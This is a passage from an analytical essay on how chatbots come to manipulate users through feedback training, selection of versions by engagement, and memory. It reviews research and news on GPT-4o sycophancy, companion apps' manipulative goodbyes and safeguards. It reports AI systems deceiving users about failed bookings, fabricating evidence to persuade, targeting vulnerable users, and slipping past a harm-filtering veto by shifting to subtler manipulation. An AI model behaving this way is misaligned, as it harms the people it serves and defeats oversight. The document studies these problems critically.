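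These notes are weak evidence of a plan. The instructions told the model to keep asking why it wanted something until it reached the root of its motivation, so it had to produce some motive. Asking for notes also changed some of the behaviour under study. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings, though it still didn't mention the error. The notes matter more as a warning to anyone who hopes to catch manipulation by reading a model's reasoning, because someone looking for malice in them would mostly have found kind intentions.

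### Remedies that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests. The table shows scores for sycophancy when answering quiz questions, sycophancy when commenting on people's work, and toxic language. Lower scores are better:

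| Chatbot | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, comments | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original model on all three tests. The test questions contained none of the cues that trigger its harmful behaviour, so it behaved well. The chatbot trained with safety examples also beat the original on all three tests, and it had the lowest scores of any chatbot for toxic language and for sycophancy in answers. It still encouraged users' harmful plans.

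The second remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and removed any that looked harmful. The researchers tried versions of the veto that used a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

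In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The veto model had seen the tool's error and had been told to treat hiding it as deception, but a discouraging remark about subtitles doesn't look like a lie. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole, because removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive for another.

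In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. If slightly indulgent replies consistently score higher than slightly stricter ones, a model can apparently become more indulgent than any example in its training data. A company that deletes every clearly harmful conversation therefore can't assume the rest are safe to learn from.

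### How far simulated users limit the result

The researchers built the flaw in the feedback themselves. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the model playing a vulnerable user that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The study is therefore good evidence that training can lead a model to exploit a flaw in feedback, even despite its safety training. It is much weaker evidence of how often real feedback has such flaws. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that consistently lead to better ratings. They also point out that testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

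The advice and booking settings support a claim about manipulation better than the therapy setting does. The vulnerable therapy users already wanted approval, so the chatbot mostly gave them what they asked for, which is extreme sycophancy. In the advice setting it changed the decisions of people who hadn't made up their minds, and in the booking setting it deceived users. The booking result is also the easiest to apply to real products. It doesn't depend on unusual users, because nobody can see a tool call that the software hides.

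Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to resemble the vulnerable ones. That is fair, but they scored every conversation, and real feedback is much sparser. Users of Meta AI put hearts on about 0.1% of its messages. If 2% of users are vulnerable and give hearts at that rate, a million replies would yield only about 20 hearts from them. A billion replies would yield about 20,000, so the largest chatbots are the most likely to learn to target vulnerable users.

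Real products provide some suggestive evidence. The researchers observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. But those platforms may also attract more vulnerable people, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

A more recent experiment supports the general mechanism with a different reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey. Another language model played a juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt after three messages, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the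 claims a prosecutor made up.

With a stubborn juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt, training raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Both models also invented more claims in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

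Wei, Desai and colleagues also examined which methods accompanied larger shifts in belief across 8,800 conversations. False information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the methods most strongly associated with success, but honest methods such as logical argument also did well. Manipulation can therefore emerge even when honesty works, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two and training may favour whichever method comes up first. But the study used simulated jurors, which may exaggerate the advantage of lying. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

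The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising that their own claims were false, so some of the new fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies. Wei, Desai and colleagues found a combination of remedies that worked fairly well, which Williams and colleagues did not. They gave guidance on acceptable methods, provided a few honest examples to imitate, and changed the reward to penalise unfair methods. This penalty applied to the unfair methods directly, whereas a veto only removes examples and leaves the reward unchanged.

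### Rewards for later reactions

So far, the chatbot's reward has depended only on how users react given their existing preferences. If its reward also depends on how they react later, the chatbot can increase it by changing what they want.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar problem in systems that recommend content. Suppose a company scores such a system by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by learning more about its users, but also by making recommendations that change who uses it, or what they like, so that clicks become easier to predict. The paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the system's data caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause the shift is hidden if the system doesn't act on it. A different training method can reveal the incentive,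 and the system's behaviour may then change unexpectedly.

Suppose a chatbot talks to Ruth twice and can be either candid or flattering each time. Her rating depends on what she currently prefers:

| Ruth's preference | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Encouragement | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Ruth starts out preferring candour, but if the chatbot flatters her in the first conversation, she will prefer encouragement by the second. A chatbot that maximises only its next rating will be candid in the first conversation, because candour earns 0.70 and flattery earns 0.50. Ruth will still prefer candour in the second conversation, so the chatbot will be candid again, for a total of 1.40. A chatbot that maximises the total will flatter her from the start, because it will get 0.50 in the first conversation and 0.95 in the second, for a total of 1.45.

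The result depends on how much the later rating counts. If the second rating has a weight of γ (gamma) relative to the first, flattery pays when:

0.50 + 0.95γ > 0.70 + 0.70γ

This holds when γ is above 0.8. Each further conversation, counted at full weight, adds 0.25 to flattery's advantage, so flattery would be 2.05 points ahead over ten conversations. A chatbot with a longer horizon has more to gain from changing Ruth early.

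The example has two answers to what Ruth really wants, so telling the chatbot to maximise that does not settle what it should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal model for such cases, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each action changes the situation and earns a reward according to one fixed rule. The new model has a family of rules, R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same reply can therefore be good under one value of θ and bad under another.

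In Ruth's case, θ is either her original preference for candour or the preference that flattery creates. Judged by her original preference, two candid conversations are worth 1.40 and two flattering ones 1.00. Judged by the preference that flattery creates, the candid conversations are worth 0.80 and the flattering ones 1.90. If each conversation is judged by her preference at the time, the flattering conversations total 1.45 and the candid ones 1.40, and these are the totals that ordinary ratings would give.

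Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. They found that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. For example, keeping to Ruth's original preference would rule out the flattery but also ignore any change of mind she had for good reasons. Allowing only what both versions of Ruth prefer would permit neither course, because they disagree about which is better.

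Developers could reward only immediate reactions. This removes the incentive to change Ruth for the sake of later rewards, but it doesn't help a user who already prefers flattery, and the harmful habits in the Williams study emerged from conversations of one or two exchanges. It isn't yet clear how much worse longer horizons would be in practice. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, harm didn't increase significantly, but training was so unstable that they blame their method.

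A company can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. If it trains every version of its chatbot on immediate ratings but keeps the one whose users return most often, it may end up with a version that happens to make people want more of its encouragement.

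## Choosing model versions by ratings and return rates

A company that keeps whichever chatbot version most people come back to can end up with one that discourages users from leaving, even if training never rewarded that behavior. If one version happens to do this slightly more and a few more people return to it as a result, the company will keep that version.

### How accidental differences add up

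Versions of a chatbot always differ in ways nobody planned, because every change to the training data or the reward has side effects. Suppose a company builds five versions for each release and keeps the one with the highest return rate. Suppose also that clinginess and return rate have a correlation of 0.3, so clingier versions do slightly better, with many exceptions. On average, the best of five random versions is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in return rate. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The winner will then be clingier than the average version by:

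0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

Few people would notice that in one release. But if each new set of five varies around the last winner in the same way, the difference grows to about 3.5 standard deviations after ten releases. Only about one in 4,000 of the versions the company might have built at the start would be that clingy.

Real drift would probably be slower, because return rates are noisy and the company also rejects versions for other reasons. But it could happen without anyone knowing that clinginess is helping, because the test results show only which version won.

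### Chai's reward for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers were unusually open about selecting for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot.

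The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a small open model fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made it bland. To make it more engaging, the researchers left its weights unchanged and used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model chose one of four candidate replies at each turn. They trained the reward model on the app's own records, so nobody had to label anything. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, didn't press the button for a different reply, or both.

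The researchers compared reward models in A/B tests, using groups of about 10,000 new users to measure retention. One test ran for thirty days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
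| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, and the paper doesn't give the original return rate. If 100 of every 1,000 new users had still been active after a month, a 30% increase would raise that number to 130.

Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this led to the 30% rise in retention. But the largest increase in length among the experiments they describe is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot, and the group with the 30% rise in retention had conversations only 17% longer. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, while avoiding replies that users would reject raised it twice as much and barely lengthened conversations. Apparently a good way to bring people back is to send them fewer bad replies, which is hardly manipulative. But Irvine and colleagues didn't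 analyse what the winning replies said, so some of the increase may have come from more manipulative methods.

Chai later compared whole chatbots in the same way. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that switched at random among three small models within a conversation. In a thirty-day test, the blend did better on retention and engagement than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had seven times as many weights as the three models combined. The researchers concluded that users found the blend more useful, though they measured only whether people came back and how much time they spent.

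### The version of GPT-4o that won its test

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' choices between two replies shown side by side, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices scored little better on science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. One person who worked on the model described a "wow" bump in daily use. Some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

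*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), by Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that by April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

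The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory may have contributed. The company had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

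The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judged HH partly by thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped to shape its replies. If people reward flattery, a flattering version will score well on such a test. The episode therefore involved both training and selection between versions, since training had already pushed HH towards flattery before it did well in the test.

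Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and found it too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees, however, told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided to release HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

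The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, such as fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. On Sunday night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

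OpenAI first explained the failure of the test's winner by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). But that doesn't easily explain a backlash that took only a weekend. Another possible reason is that the A/B test averaged over everyone in it, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Most of the others may have gone on liking HH. OpenAI's account includes no figures that would settle why the model failed so quickly.

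The return to the earlier version, known as GG, was also an imperfect remedy. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose. A company can't keep a version's better coding without also keeping its flattery, at least until the next round of training.

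The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The model version HH can't account for all of them, because Altman was already receiving worrying emails from users in March, before its release. We also can't tell from a list of cases how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

### GPT-5, a usage target and GPT-4o's retirement

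OpenAI measured sycophancy directly for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5 had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. An A/B test can therefore detect flattery if the company measures it along with clicks and visits.

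GPT-5 also brought a faster way of choosing between models, a program called a router that sent each message either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router as continuously trained on signals that include when people switch models, which replies they prefer and whether answers are correct. The router could choose only among models that OpenAI had already released.

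Many users found GPT-5 cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 friendlier with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena. The company said it had by then adjusted training so that user feedback wouldn't carry too much weight, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety tests.

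The target for daily users shows that commercial pressure to win users back came soon after a safety improvement that some of them disliked. It doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT clingier, because faster and more reliable replies could also raise the number of daily users, and the company's head of products wanted those too.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though some business accounts kept it until April. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because only customers on paid plans had access and they had to select it instead of the default.

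Later models kept some of what people liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This is better than making the chatbot warmer for everyone, since people who dislike warmth can turn it down. But those who turn it up may include the people it affects most.

### Whether return visits show usefulness

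In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks how regularly they come back, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

This argument has some merit. Few people keep returning to a tool that wastes their time, and a month of visits can reflect the consequences of bad advice, which an immediate thumbs-up can't. Chai's results also support the argument, since the reward model that best avoided unwanted replies raised retention more than the one that predicted longer conversations.

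But suppose 400 of every 1,000 people who try the old version of a chatbot come back the following week, compared with 430 for the new version. The new version may simply have served 30 more people well. Or 45 more may have come back because they were becoming dependent on it, while its manner put off 15 who would otherwise have returned:

45 − 15 = 30

The return rate is 43% in both cases. With 10,000 users in each group, the confidence interval for the increase would run from about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, so the company could be confident that the increase was real. A larger test would narrow the interval but wouldn't help tell the two explanations apart.

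Fewer return visits can be a sign that a chatbot is helping its users. Someone who gets a clear answer about her pension may have no reason to open the chatbot again that week. OpenAI accepts a similar point about time, that spending less of it in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

To find out what happened, the company would have to ask returning users whether they got what they came for and whether they wanted to use the chatbot less. It would also have to ask people who left why they did. Asking more than once would help, because how much users want a chatbot and how much they like it can change in opposite directions over a few weeks.

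OpenAI also argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will choose to subscribe. A subscription is a stronger sign of value than a visit, but people also pay to keep something they are attached to. One of the users whose protests brought GPT-4o back for subscribers felt that the new model had "killed off" a friend, according to the article Low reprinted. Return visits and renewals are fairly good evidence of usefulness when people can check the results, as programmers can, but much weaker evidence when people come for company or personal advice.

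### Companion apps' replies to goodbyes

A chatbot's attempts to keep a user talking are easier to recognise after the user says goodbye, because the user has stated what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers examined the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

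Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

To see whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with a plain farewell or one of five tactics, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary company's chatbot and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100:

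| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: there is one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: it pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: it demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
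| Neediness: it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed because the hook made them curious or because several of the other tactics made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among a sample of those who wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. In another experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship. However, ten extra minutes is a short time, and the participants were paid and new to the chatbot.

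The choice of measure would affect which of these tactics survived an A/B test. A company that kept whichever version had the longest conversations would favour all five. Selecting by return rate could remove clumsy manipulation but leave the kind that people tolerate. If people act on their stated intentions, a company that selected this way would tend to reject restraint, pressure and neediness, which supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. But it could easily keep the hook, which held people longest and made them no more likely to say they would quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell.

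ChatGPT developed a milder version of the same behavior. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut back on teasing endings, including the phrase "you'll never believe". Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update* reports that users had complained that the endings were meant to prolong conversations, and that some had stopped using ChatGPT. Complaints can lead a company to correct such a tactic, at least when it is obvious enough to annoy people.

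The companion apps used their tactics after only four exchanges, so the tactics were part of the apps' ordinary behaviour and did not develop over a long relationship. It is still unknown whether the apps learned the tactics or somebody designed them. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that firms have a motive to use them, but leave open whether they came from optimising the models, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of fine-tuning.

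Rewarding engagement doesn't by itself explain the differences between apps. Chai, which had openly rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking, had the lowest rate of the five. Its reward model may have learned to score pleading low because pleading drives people away, or its chatbot may have changed a great deal between 2023 and the audit. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character might object to a goodbye just to stay in role. The absence of the behaviour on Flourish suggests that it is avoidable, but one app can't show whether a focus on wellbeing was the reason.

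A company could find out whether selection or design caused the clinging replies by running the same farewell test on its old versions. If clinging replies were no more common among the versions it built than among those it rejected, but became more common with each version it chose, selection would be the likely cause. If they appeared as soon as somebody changed the chatbot's instructions, the cause would be design.

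### What advertising and subscriptions reward

Subscriptions and advertising both reward a company for bringing people back. But a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for a thousand messages as for ten, and the thousand cost more to answer, so the company gains from long conversations only if they help keep that person subscribed. With advertising, every further conversation is another opportunity to sell something.

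OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that less time in ChatGPT was often a good sign, before the chatbot's advertising business began in February 2026. By October, ads were running in 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The advertising helps pay for a free service, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's total audience at more than a billion people a week.

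Just after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, ChatGPT's advertising was on pace to bring in $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure follows a shopping peak and may not last.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the advertising system uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several messages, then runs an auction for the advertising space. A longer conversation can give the system a clearer idea of what to offer. That gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, but this isn't evidence that it selects its models to produce them. It isn't publicly known whether the company considers advertising revenue when choosing between versions.

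Companies that sell subscriptions are also under pressure to keep their customers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with cancellations in April 2026. A version that people find hard to give up would help with both problems, and so would one that does their work better.

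The companion apps show that the source of income doesn't determine how a chatbot behaves. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie tried to hold on to users about four times as often as Chai. Replika, which had no advertising, did so more than twice as often as Chai.

Still, a company would find a small rise in the return rate hard to turn down. Going from 400 to 430 returning users in every 1,000 is an increase of 7.5%. If ChatGPT's advertising income rose in proportion from its pace of $2 billion a year, the new version would bring in an extra $150 million a year. It would bring in the same amount if the rise came from making 45 people dependent and driving 15 away as it would if it came from serving 30 more people well.

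## Safeguards and which route of adaptation each one reaches

Several safeguards could help keep a chatbot from learning to manipulate its users, but most reach only some of the four routes of adaptation. For example, if Ruth deletes everything ChatGPT has stored about her, the next version may still flatter her because flattery earned clicks from other people.

| Safeguard | Within a conversation | Stored memory | Retraining | Choice of version |
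|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the reward | Indirectly, through the new weights | Indirectly, through the new weights | Yes | Only if the company also changes how it picks the winner |
| Tests before release | Yes, if the test conversations are long enough | Only if the test includes memories | Yes | Yes |
| Memory controls | No | Yes | Only by keeping some data out of future training | No |

Disclosure and lessons for users reach none of the four routes. They aim to make people harder to influence, whatever the chatbot has learned.

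### Rating advice after the outcome

One way to change the reward is to ask for ratings later, when people know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with small Llama models that advised shoppers. The shoppers couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot about them. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rated the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, the shopper rated it only after another model had simulated the outcome, for example by revealing that a television lacked the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

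As chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but their purchases got worse. One of these chatbots told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. "True utility" in the table is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that has it:

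| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these chatbots, and the company could easily have released the one that misled its customers. Hindsight feedback can therefore inform the choice of version only if the company also follows up with its test users later.

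The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. Raising a shopper's hopes no longer earns a better rating if the shopper learns the truth before giving it. But nobody can simulate Ruth's life after her resignation as reliably as a shopper's discovery that a television lacks 8K resolution. The company could wait a year and ask her, but by then the chatbot may have changed what she wants, and rewarding it for her later approval would strengthen the incentive to change it.

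Measures that depend less on Ruth's mood would be safer. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes several long-term outcomes, including less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Accuracy is the hardest of these for a chatbot to fake, since somebody can check Ruth's beliefs about her pension against the rules.

### Penalising agreement and leaving out user ratings

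A company can also subtract points for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The corrected reward for a reply to someone with a false belief is:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

Here r is the reward model's score, A is 1 if the reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the penalty.

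Suppose a model endorses a particular false belief 20% of the time before training, and the reward model scores endorsements one point higher than corrections. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, or about 2.7, which raises the rate to about 40%. Setting λ to one point cancels the advantage and keeps the rate at 20%. If corrections already score higher, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

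To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote questions that included a user's mistake and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the replies more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

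Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. When training GPT-5, OpenAI similarly scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This may explain much of the fall in sycophancy that OpenAI measured afterwards.

The penalty's main weakness is that it depends on detecting agreement. People often imply their opinions, and a model trained to avoid explicit agreement could learn to agree in subtler ways that the detector misses. The penalty also covers only false beliefs. "I should leave my job" isn't clearly false, so a chatbot could encourage Ruth to resign without penalty.

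The simplest safeguard is to leave user ratings out of training. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate replies to their own questions make a reward model more sycophantic than independent raters do, because they share the misconceptions in those questions. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits Meta's experience with BlenderBot 3, where paid workers' judgments were more useful than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI kept user ratings after April 2025 but limited their weight.

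Independent raters can't tell whether the advice helped. A company that bans thumbs-up clicks from training can still select the chatbot version that gets the most of them.

### Tests before release

Release tests can catch a manipulative habit whether it came from retraining or selection, because they examine the finished version. OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance in October 2025, and its newer form uses simulated users who try to draw the model into unhealthy attachment over a long conversation. The simulated users react to what the model writes, so the test can reveal problems that appear only after many turns.

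OpenAI's published scores for emotional reliance fell and then partly recovered across recent models. OpenAI reports that 98.5% of GPT-5.4's messages complied with its policy on emotional reliance, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 broke the policy nearly six times as often as GPT-5.4. The company built the test from cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. On another set of deliberately difficult prompts, OpenAI's older voice model scored 0.72 out of 1 for emotional reliance, and its replacement scored 0.91.

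To test stored memory, a simulated user would have to come back repeatedly, with the notes from each session carried into the next, because even a long conversation is only one session. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's attachment grew while their enjoyment faded, a change that would not have shown up in a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports lasting effects even on typical users and calls for more experiments that follow people over time.

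Tests also need to separate vulnerable users from everyone else. Suppose an old version gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations. In a new version, the rate rises to 30% for the 2% of users who are vulnerable and stays at 1% for everyone else. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the expected number of harmful conversations rises only from 10 to about 16, which could easily be chance. In 1,000 conversations with vulnerable users, it rises from 10 to 300.

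Testers can create such users by writing profiles and inserting them into the context, as a memory feature would. They should ask the chatbot the same question with different profiles, because a difference between its replies is evidence of targeting. But the chatbot may have learned a cue that the testers haven't thought of. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to target people who liked red, and a test with profiles describing loneliness or addiction could have missed this targeting.

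Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted how often it would misbehave by having it write the next reply in conversations that people had had with GPT-5.5. Real conversations contain cues that no tester would invent. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies might appear as 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to reveal large changes. However, GPT-5.5 had shaped each conversation up to that point, so the method can't show where the new model would have led the user from the start. It also produces averages across all users unless somebody sorts the results by type of user.

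### What memory controls remove

Viewing, editing and deleting memories gives users direct control over one route of adaptation, but removing a piece of information can mean deleting it in several places. Suppose Ruth wants ChatGPT to stop using the note "Dislikes cautious advice". According to OpenAI, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete its source. If she deletes only the original chat, the saved note may remain. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT may draw on the chat instead. To remove the information, she has to delete both, along with any copies in the memory summary, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days.

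Turning memory off doesn't delete a user's past chats, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. She also can't always tell whether a memory affected a reply. ChatGPT may list sources beneath the reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped it.

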